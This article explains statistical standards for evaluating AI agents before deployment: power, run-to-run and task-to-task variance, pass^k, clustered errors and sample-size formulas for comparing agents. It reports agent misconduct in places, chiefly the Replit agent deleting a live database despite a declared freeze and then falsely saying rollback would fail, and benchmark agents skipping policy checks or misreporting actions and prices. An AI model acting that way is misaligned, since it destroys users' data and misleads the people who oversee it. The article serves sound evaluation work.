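# Evidence standards for deploying AI agents: statistical power, model diversity and human-labelled violations

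## What an evaluation before deployment has to show

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can look up an order, edit a file or pay out money. The model writes commands, and the software around it carries them out and returns the results. Evaluation before deployment means running the agent on test cases, in a setting where its mistakes do little harm, and using the results to decide whether to let it act on real accounts and systems.

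El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish evaluation from risk assessment. In a risk assessment, an organisation decides in advance which harms matter and how much of each it will accept. Evaluation measures how often the failures happen, and the results inform the decision to approve the agent, widen its powers, or withdraw it.

Test results can support a decision about deployment only if they meet certain standards. One is statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Power grows with the number of test cases and attempts. Another is model diversity, meaning that a finding about agents in general has held up on several independent models. When a test measures whether an agent follows its rules, someone also has to establish that a rule was broken. The most direct evidence is a human-labelled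 violation, which a person identifies by checking the record of the agent's actions against a written rule.

### A refund agent

A customer-service agent for an online shop, for example, might read customers' messages, look up their orders and issue refunds under a written policy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a policy of this kind for a simulated shop. The agent must first establish who the customer is, by email address or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. Before it changes anything in the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer. It may accept returns only for delivered orders, and the refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

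The refund agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is made up of the prompts, the tools, the memory, the rules for retrying after an error and the loop that runs them all. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the model Devstral-2 on 500 software-repair tasks with two scaffolds, and it solved 63.5% of the tasks with one and 34.9% with the other. It therefore makes little sense to evaluate a model in one scaffold and deploy it in another.

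A task is one test item, consisting of an instruction, an environment and a rule for judging the outcome. For the refund agent, the instruction might describe a customer who wants to return a water bottle, and a second language model plays that customer. The environment is a copy of the shop's database, and the rule is that the database must end up with exactly that return in it. A run is one attempt at the task. The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next because its messages and the simulated customer's messages vary. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and response. A grader assigns the verdict automatically and can be either a program that inspects the final database or another language model. A violation is an action that breaks a stated rule or authority limit, whether or not the task succeeds. Terms vary between sources, and Anthropic's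 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for run, "transcript" for trajectory and "harness" for scaffold.

### Task success and rule compliance

Suppose a customer gives an order number and a user ID, and the agent refunds the right bottle to the right card without asking for an email address or a name. The final database is correct, so a grader that checks only the database records a success. But the agent has broken the policy, and it would also have paid a stranger who had the same two numbers. Conversely, an agent that stops because it cannot confirm the customer's identity may fail the task without breaking any rule.

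Yao and colleagues acknowledged the gap in their own benchmark. Their grader compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information. They note that a full score may be necessary for a good run but not sufficient, because the agent could have issued a return without the customer's confirmation. One of their experiments suggests that the score can be only loosely connected to following the policy. When they removed the policy from the instructions of an agent built on GPT-4o, its success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of the successes did not depend on having the policy to read. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more intricate, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. These scores come from 2024 models and are out of date, but a better model does not fix the weakness in the grader.

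A fuller set of graders helps, such as the one Anthropic sketches for a refund task. One check requires that the refund was processed, and another requires that the agent called an identity-verification tool and refunded no more than $100. As sketched, the second check confirms that the agent called the tool, but not that it waited for the result before issuing the refund. Confirming that requires another check or a person who reads the trajectory.

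In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, four runs per task, and had GPT-5 judge each run on six criteria, including whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether it reported prices and bookings truthfully. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes failed at least one criterion, depending on the model and the domain. The ranking of the models also changed when these runs no longer counted as successes. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%.

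These totals cover more than violations in the sense used here, because the scheme also counts an unanswered question or a misquoted price against a run. The judge found that actions followed the policy in 91% of GPT-5's retail runs and 50% of Mistral's, which is still a wide gap, but GPT-5 was judging its own runs. The researchers read all 131 of the tainted airline successes and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. This is good evidence that the flagged cases were real, but it doesn't show how many cases the judge missed. The skipped identity check is only an illustration, since all three models had perfect scores for matching accounts to the authenticated customer.

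### The Replit deletion

Violations of this kind also occur outside benchmarks. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from conversation, deleted a user's live database. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application with the agent. According to SaaStr, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). The Stack, a trade publication, reported that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback function that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and said it was "unacceptable and should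 never be possible".

Most of the detail comes from the person who suffered the loss. The agent said it had "panicked" at empty query results, but it generated that explanation when asked, so it is poor evidence of the cause. A single incident is also no basis for estimating how often such failures happen, but it does show what a success rate can miss. A test that scored the agent only on whether the requested features worked would not have checked whether it obeyed the freeze. A test in an isolated environment would have missed the condition that made the error so damaging, which was that development and live data shared one database. The SaaStr team had not realised this. Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Users who came back after those changes were, strictly speaking, working with a different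 agent in a different environment.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the deletion as an example of the gap between benchmark performance and results in real use. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from pilot to production, roughly as aircraft systems must pass certification. Each minimum would be a number, and someone would have to show that the agent meets it.

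### Three kinds of claim

A deployer may want to use the same test to support different kinds of claims. "This agent breaks the refund policy in fewer than one conversation in a hundred" is a limit claim. "The new agent breaks it less often than the old one" is a comparison claim. "Forcing an identity check before every payment reduces violations" is a general claim, because it is not about a particular agent. El Filali and Bedar make a related distinction between testing that a change has broken nothing, ranking systems, and measuring capability scientifically. They attribute much of the confusion about benchmarks to people treating these purposes as interchangeable.

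A limit claim depends most on human-labelled violations, because the violation rate has to be right in absolute terms and every labelling error changes it directly. If the refund agent breaks the policy in 2% of conversations and the grader misses half the cases, the report will show 1% and the agent will appear to be right at its limit. In a comparison, missed violations do less harm if they affect both agents equally. Graders can also mark good behaviour as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, and someone had to inspect the case to see that the customer got a better result than the expected answer would have given. A limit claim also needs many runs, since rare violations seldom turn up in a small test.

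Risk assessment should determine the limit, which depends on who sees the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who approves each step, but unacceptable when nobody does. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

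A general claim about agents mainly requires testing diverse models, because a finding about one model may not hold for others. The failures that Cao and colleagues read by hand varied considerably between models. Misreported data, such as invented flight details or wrong refund sums, made up 28.4% of Mistral's errors and 5.4% of GPT-5's. Mismatches between what the agent said it had done and what it did, often a promised action that never followed, made up 18.9% of GPT-5's errors and 2.2% of Kimi's. A safeguard that compared every quoted price with the database would look valuable in a trial on Mistral and nearly pointless in a trial on GPT-5. Running more tasks on one model does not solve this, because it only makes the result for that model more precise. Testing a single scaffold limits a general claim in the same way, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study,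 which covered 15 models but only one scaffold per benchmark. A company that tests the one agent it deploys does not need model diversity, at least until it replaces the model.

Comparison claims depend most on power, and to see why takes a few terms from statistics.

### Intervals, power and detectable differences

Any test uses a sample of tasks, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the measured value. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated at the usual 95% level would contain the true value, according to the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute.

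Suppose the refund agent attempts 200 randomly drawn tasks, one run each, and breaks the policy in 40 of them, a measured violation rate of 20%. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the 95% interval as the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 14.5% to 25.5%.

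Now the shop has a new version of the agent and wants to know whether it is better. Three quantities describe such a comparison:

- The significance level is the false-alarm rate that the tester accepts: the probability of declaring a difference when there is none. The convention is 5%.
- Power, as above, is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Testers commonly aim for 80%.
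- The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with the chosen power.

Suppose the old version's true violation rate is 20% and the new version's is 15%, a real improvement that would spare one customer in twenty. The shop runs each version on its own 200 tasks. At the 5% significance level the power of this test is only about 26%, so roughly three such tests in four would miss the improvement. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 10 points, a fall from 20% to 10%. To detect the fall to 15% with that power, the shop would need about 900 tasks for each version. (It could manage with fewer by giving both versions the same tasks.)

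A test with too little power can miss both improvements and deteriorations. Missing a deterioration is more dangerous for a deployer. If the new version is 5 points worse, the same small test will usually show "no significant difference", which the deployer can easily mistake for evidence that the new version is safe to release.

Low power also makes reported differences hard to trust. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, the best and worst scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each agent could therefore be due to chance. Published gains are often about that size. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on automatic methods for improving agents and found a median of 3.4 points. To detect a true gap of that size with 80% power, a researcher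 would have to repeat each improvement method from start to finish 5 to 23 times, depending on the benchmark. A gap of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of the reported margins, would require 33 to 181 repetitions.

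## Variation between runs and variation between tasks

The refund agent's standard error of 2.8 points came from 200 tasks with one run each. It includes uncertainty from which tasks the shop happened to draw and from how the agent happened to behave on them. Adding tasks reduces both. Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty from the agent's behaviour, which is very small for some agents.

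Miller separates the two by splitting the score on each task into the agent's long-run average on that task and a random deviation on the run at hand. The long-run averages differ from task to task; call their variance B, for between tasks. The deviations have a variance of their own on each task; call its mean over all tasks W, for within tasks. With n tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the mean score is

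√( B/n + W/(nK) )

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second, so no number of runs can bring the standard error below √(B/n).

### Two agents that succeed 70% of the time

Suppose the shop tests two candidate agents on 100 tasks. The steady agent handles 70 of them correctly every time and fails the same 30 every time, perhaps because all 30 involve an order paid for with two gift cards. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of handling each task correctly. After one run per task, both score about 70%, and the shop can't tell from the results which agent is which.

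The steady agent has B = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and W = 0, while the erratic agent has B = 0 and W = 0.21. With one run per task, both have a standard error of √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. Five runs per task reduce the erratic agent's standard error to √(0.21/500), or about 2.0 points. The steady agent's stays at 4.6 points because the four extra runs on each task repeat the first result.

Two further measures help distinguish variation between runs from variation between tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks. If five customers bring the same request, pass^5 is the chance that the agent handles all five correctly. Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on the task. It equals 1 if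 the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if its success rate is 50% on every task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Standard error, one run per task | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Standard error, five runs per task | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| pass^5 | 70% | 17% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

The shop could deploy the steady agent and have a person handle every order with two gift cards. This wouldn't work with the erratic agent, which may fail on any request. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission on draft evaluation guidance, argues for repeated runs on this basis, since mitigations can be targeted only when an agent fails on the same tasks each time.

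If the shop could try each task five times and keep the best attempt, the comparison would reverse, with the erratic agent succeeding on 99.8% of tasks and the steady one still on 70%. That is a fair way to judge an agent that drafts code for a test suite to check, but not one that issues refunds, because the shop cannot simply discard a refund that has gone to the wrong card. As *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) puts it, an agent whose tool calls have side effects "does not get free retries".

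### Estimating consistency from a few runs

Both measures are easy to overestimate. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that raising each task's observed success rate to the fifth power and averaging the results gives an estimate of pass^5 that is biased upwards. With five runs per task, the estimate for the erratic agent would average about 31%, when the true value is 17%. By luck, some tasks succeed in all five runs and others in two, and the fifth power raises the estimate for the lucky tasks more than it lowers it for the unlucky ones. Calculated from five runs, as Rabanser and colleagues do, the erratic agent's outcome consistency would also be too high, averaging 0.33 instead of 0.16.

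Testers can estimate pass^k without bias. For each task, they calculate the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded, then average these shares across tasks. With seven successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the task contributes 8.3%. With exactly k runs per task, the estimate is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded.

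The bias shows up in published figures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) evaluates agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. It gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, calculated by the obvious method, but GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks (8.7%).

The unbiased estimate needs at least k runs per task, which becomes expensive when k is large. To extrapolate from fewer runs, Tironi and colleagues treat each task's success rate as a draw from a flexible distribution, fit that distribution to the success counts from all the tasks together, and calculate pass^k from the fit. They tested this on reasoning benchmarks with 80 recorded runs per task. When they used ten of the runs to predict pass^60, their predictions were off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. They recommend the direct count where k runs exist. Extrapolation also cannot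 make up for a shortage of tasks: with 30 tasks and five runs, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They have not tested the method on agents, whose failures may be less regular than failures on mathematics problems.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The steady agent's standard error of 4.6 points may look odd, because a second run on the same 100 tasks would give exactly the same score. Whether 4.6 is right depends on what the score is meant to measure.

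*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is an agent's expected score on the fixed set of tasks in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark's tasks are assumed to be drawn from. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of tasks adds no error, so the B term drops out and the standard error is √(W/(nK)). One run per task then measures the steady agent exactly and the erratic agent to within 4.6 points. For generalised accuracy, the standard error includes both terms.

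Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. In *New Report*, its announcement of the paper, NIST explains that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √n, is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. This happens when one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but there are too few questions to show that it would be better on similar ones.

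A shop about to deploy an agent wants generalised accuracy, because its customers will bring tasks that are not in the benchmark. However, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that generalising to new tasks of the same kind does not establish that the benchmark represents real use. If the shop wrote its 100 tasks from last year's complaints, the interval describes accuracy only on complaints like those.

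Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, the model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI system's ability plus a term for the question's easiness, and treats the easiness terms as random draws from a common distribution. They fitted such models to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The accuracy estimates were close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals.

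The fitted models also separate B from W. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of BIG-Bench Hard puzzles. On "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, they tended to get the same question right or wrong each time, like the steady agent, and the questions differed more from one another. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question, as with the erratic agent.

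The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, chiefly that the statistical model describes the questions correctly. Evaluators can partly check these assumptions, and fitting the model can expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. None of the three benchmarks tests agents that use tools, so the intervals may not narrow by the same amount for such agents.

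### Related tasks

The formula assumes independent tasks, but benchmark tasks often come in families, such as ten variants of one refund dispute. An agent that misunderstands the dispute will tend to fail all ten, so the tenth variant adds little information. If the agent always passed or failed a whole family together, 200 tasks in 20 families would provide no more information than 20 independent tasks.

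The effective number of tasks is usually between 20 and 200. If n tasks come in families of m, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With families of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the refund agent's 200 tasks give as much information as about 36 independent tasks, and its standard error rises from 2.8 points to 6.6.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add to the usual variance a term for every pair of tasks in the same family. Using Anthropic's models, he measured how much this matters on three question sets:

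- On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.
- On MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.
- On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

An evaluator who skipped the correction on DROP would report an interval a third as wide as it should be.

Repeated runs of one task also form a family, so they are not independent. Treating the steady agent's 500 runs as 500 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.0 points, but the uncertainty in generalised accuracy is 4.6 points. The correct figure comes from averaging each task's runs first and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds a level above the tasks, so that scenarios contain tasks and tasks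 contain runs. For the refund agent, the scenarios might be lost parcels, wrong sizes and duplicate charges. A test with hundreds of tasks in these three scenarios gives little evidence about the agent's performance in a fourth.

### How much real agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation between runs using three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Devstral-2. They tested each model in two scaffolds at two sampling temperatures, making twelve configurations. Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Each configuration made ten attempts at each of the 500 software-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The experiment produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

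The best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although nothing changed between benchmark runs. Qwen3-32B in one scaffold, for example, averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation across benchmark runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. Of the six pairings of model and scaffold, four varied more and two varied as much as before. In theory, a model at temperature zero always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one), so every run should be identical. In practice, rounding errors in the hardware and the way the server batches requests can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, although Devstral-2's barely changed.

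Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to get cleaner results, even where doing so removes the randomness. Suppose a model's chances of answering each of a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero each chance becomes 0 or 1, which makes the model consistent but no more accurate. W disappears and B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run is unchanged, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

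The trajectories diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at normal temperature and 56 at temperature zero. One pair of runs shows how a trivial difference can grow. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B tried twice to make a page-handling class in the Django web framework iterable, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same. Then one run set out to search for the class, and the other to look through the source code. The first searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

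These agents fall between the steady and erratic extremes, and the formula shows roughly where. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in the simpler scaffold. If all its variation had been within tasks, its scores would have had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across benchmark runs. The observed standard deviation was 1.1 points, half as large, so about a quarter of the variance was within tasks. The same calculation gives about half for DeepSWE-preview, which scored 34.4% in the other scaffold. The pass^5 results are consistent with this. Devstral-2's pass^5 was 49.1%, compared with the 10% expected from a wholly erratic agent with the same success rate. DeepSWE-preview's was 15.5%, less than half its success rate.

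The experiment covers one benchmark, and its models are well behind the current ones. Results on newer agents suggest that differences between tasks usually account for most of the variation in scores. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. The formula then gives a standard error of 4.6 points with one run per task, 4.2 with five and 4.1 with unlimited runs. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where seven recent models attempted 100 engineering tasks five times each, the 95% intervals were 3.3 to 5.5 points either side of the score for the choice of tasks, but only 0.4 to 1.9 points for run-to-run noise.

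*ExpertCrowd-SWE* concludes that rerunning agents on a fixed set of 100 tasks barely changes the scores. This is compatible with Bjarnason and colleagues' warning about single runs because the two concern different claims. The width of an interval for generalised accuracy depends mostly on the tasks. When two agents attempt the same tasks, however, much of the task variation cancels out of the difference between their scores, and noise between runs becomes a larger part of the remaining variation. This noise also determines how many runs a comparison needs.

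A stable overall score can also hide unstable results on individual tasks, because the variations average out. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up programs, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to be inconsistent. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, but of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 changed between runs. The Sonnet agent passed 24 of its 87 tasks at least once in five runs and only 12 every time. In a single run, some of the other 12 would have counted as successes, with nothing to distinguish them from the tasks the agent passed every time.

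### Reliability as more than a success rate

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more dependable as well as more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks. GAIA sets 165 research questions that require web browsing and file handling. From τ-bench they used only 26 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They scored four dimensions with twelve measures:

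- Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that survives reworded instructions, changed data formats and tool faults, which the researchers injected with a probability of 20%.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence after each task with whether it succeeded.
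- Safety combines the frequency of violations with their severity, as judged by GPT-4o from the trajectories.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. They handled timeouts and malformed responses well, but some did worse when a user phrased the same request differently.

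Recent models did improve in other respects. Their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. This makes the improvement in average confidence less useful to a deployer, who would want the agent to hand over those tasks. Recent models also committed markedly fewer violations on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

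The researchers acknowledge that they used only one scaffold per benchmark, that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that using a language model to find violations introduces errors. The choice of measures is also partly subjective. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which they say may overstate how consistent agents are at the settings that maximise accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues' results reduce this last concern, at least for coding agents.

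With 26 tasks, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of up to 9 points for generalised accuracy, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. Outcome consistency is 1 both for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails, such as an agent that skips the identity check in every conversation. On the hardest GAIA questions, some models became more consistent, probably because they got nearly everything wrong. This is a reason to report pass^k alongside outcome consistency.

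### Whether better agents make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is still worth measuring separately, because current agents are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They accept that separate measurement would become pointless in the limit, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and has no failures to predict.

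Some recent results favour the objection more than their reply suggests. *APIFlow-Bench* gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks requiring long chains of dependent tool calls. For the strongest models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average success rate, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra operated a computer through 50 tasks, five times each, at its low effort setting. It fully succeeded on 42 tasks in every run and on six in none, so only two tasks had results that varied between runs, which makes it very nearly the steady agent. For agents like this, a second run of the same task adds little, and the money would be better spent on new tasks. However, the testers needed repeated runs to find out that the agent was this steady.

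Other strong models are not like this. On the 507 business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 87% of tasks, and its pass^20 was 22%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success, with 58.3%, but second by pass^20, with 46.9%. A shop that chose by the average would have preferred at least two agents that were less dependable on repeated requests. (The same upward bias affects these pass^20 figures, so the true values are probably somewhat lower.)

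The objection also assumes that success in the test environment carries over to a less orderly one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares tasks in a clean environment with versions of the same tasks that contain hazards. The five models with the highest success rates on the clean versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, almost twice the drop of the five lowest. All 13 models that attempted each task four times lost more through tasks they now failed every time than through tasks they now solved only sometimes. GPT-5.6 sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions even when the best of four attempts counted. No number of repeated runs in the clean environment would have revealed these failures, because the clean test did not contain the tasks that the agents consistently failed.

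## How many runs and tasks a comparison of two agents needs

Comparing two agents' benchmark accuracy, which is their accuracy on the tasks a shop already has, requires enough runs. Comparing their generalised accuracy, which is their accuracy on new requests, also requires enough tasks. Separate formulas give the number of runs and the number of tasks.

### Runs on a fixed set of tasks

Suppose each agent completes n benchmark runs, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ across runs. Each agent's average score then has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% significance level, the tester declares a difference when the gap between the averages exceeds 1.96 times that standard error.

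The observed gap scatters around the true gap, δ. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

n = 2 (z for significance + z for power)² × σ² / δ²

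The squared sum is about 7.85. If σ is 1.5 points and the true gain is 2 points, n is 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4, or 8.8, which rounds up to 9 benchmark runs per agent. If the true gain is only 1 point, n quadruples to 35.3, which rounds up to 36. The table gives the runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest σ in the experiment on 500 software-repair tasks.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
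|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards require more runs. Detecting the 2-point gain at median σ takes 15 runs for 95% power, or 20 runs at a significance level of 0.1%.

The smallest entries in the table are too low. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed a test for normality, although ten runs are too few to reveal a moderate departure. A more important assumption is that the tester already knows σ. If a tester makes two runs of each agent and estimates σ from those runs, the power to detect a 2-point gain at σ = 0.7 falls from about 80% to under 40%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) repeats a recommendation from reinforcement learning research to make at least 20 pilot runs before relying on an estimate of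 σ.

A tester also cannot borrow σ from another benchmark, because σ depends on the number of tasks. Noise on individual tasks averages out, so on 100 tasks of the same kind, σ would be about 3.4 points instead of 1.5, and detecting the 2-point gain would take 45 runs instead of 9. Either way, each agent makes 4,500 attempts. The number of runs needed also depends on the kind of task. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten models play five games, such as auctions, against one another. The share of pairings in which they could detect a difference levelled off only at about 150 repetitions, whereas on question-answering benchmarks about five repetitions make results much more stable.

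These run counts apply only to accuracy on the benchmark itself. Thirty-six runs might be enough to establish a 1-point gain on the 500 software-repair tasks, but they would not establish that the gain holds on 500 other tasks.

### Tasks for a claim about new requests

Suppose the shop adds a safeguard that forces an identity check before every refund, and hopes that it will halve violations from 10% of conversations to 5%. It tests the old version on one random group of tasks and the new version on another, with one run per task. A violation rate p has a variance of p(1 − p) per task, so the number of tasks in each group is

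n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05²

This comes to about 430 tasks per group, or 860 in all.

The shop needs fewer if it gives both versions the same tasks. On each task, either both versions break the policy, neither does, only the old one does, or only the new one does. Tasks on which the versions agree don't help show which is better, so McNemar's test (1947) uses only the tasks on which they disagree, called discordant pairs. If the versions were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one. With 20 discordant pairs, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur 4.1% of the time, so a 15 to 5 split is significant at the 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur 11.5% of the time, so a 14 to 6 split is not significant.

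The required number of tasks now depends on the discordance rate d, the share of tasks on which the versions disagree:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Discordance rate | Only the old version violates | Only the new version violates | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 150 |
| 8% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 244 |
| 14% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 432 |

If the two versions' outcomes differ on 5% of tasks (a discordance rate of 5%), the safeguard prevents half the violations and never causes a new one. At 14%, the two versions' outcomes are unrelated, and the comparison is only as precise as one with separate groups of tasks, though the shop still writes half as many tasks. A rate of 8% is plausible for planning, but the shop should estimate its own from a pilot.

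The figure of 150 is slightly too low because the formula is an approximation. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates the exact requirement. Under the coin-toss assumption, five discordant pairs have a 6.25% chance of all going in the same direction, so a significant result needs at least six. On a benchmark of 60 tasks, the observed gap must therefore be at least 10 percentage points. A change that truly improved 5% of tasks and harmed none would produce a significant result on that benchmark only 7.9% of the time, and reaching 80% power would require 157 tasks.

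Pairing helps less when agents are erratic. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would disagree with an identical copy of itself on 42% of tasks, exactly as often as two unrelated agents with that success rate. Repeated runs reduce this noise, and the formula that Miller introduced for planning language-model evaluations, adapted from textbook experimental design, covers both runs and tasks:

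n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / δ²

Here K is the number of runs per task, and W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' within-task variances. D measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task, and it is small when the same tasks are hard for both. For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, D is not needed, and solving for K gives the earlier formula for benchmark runs.

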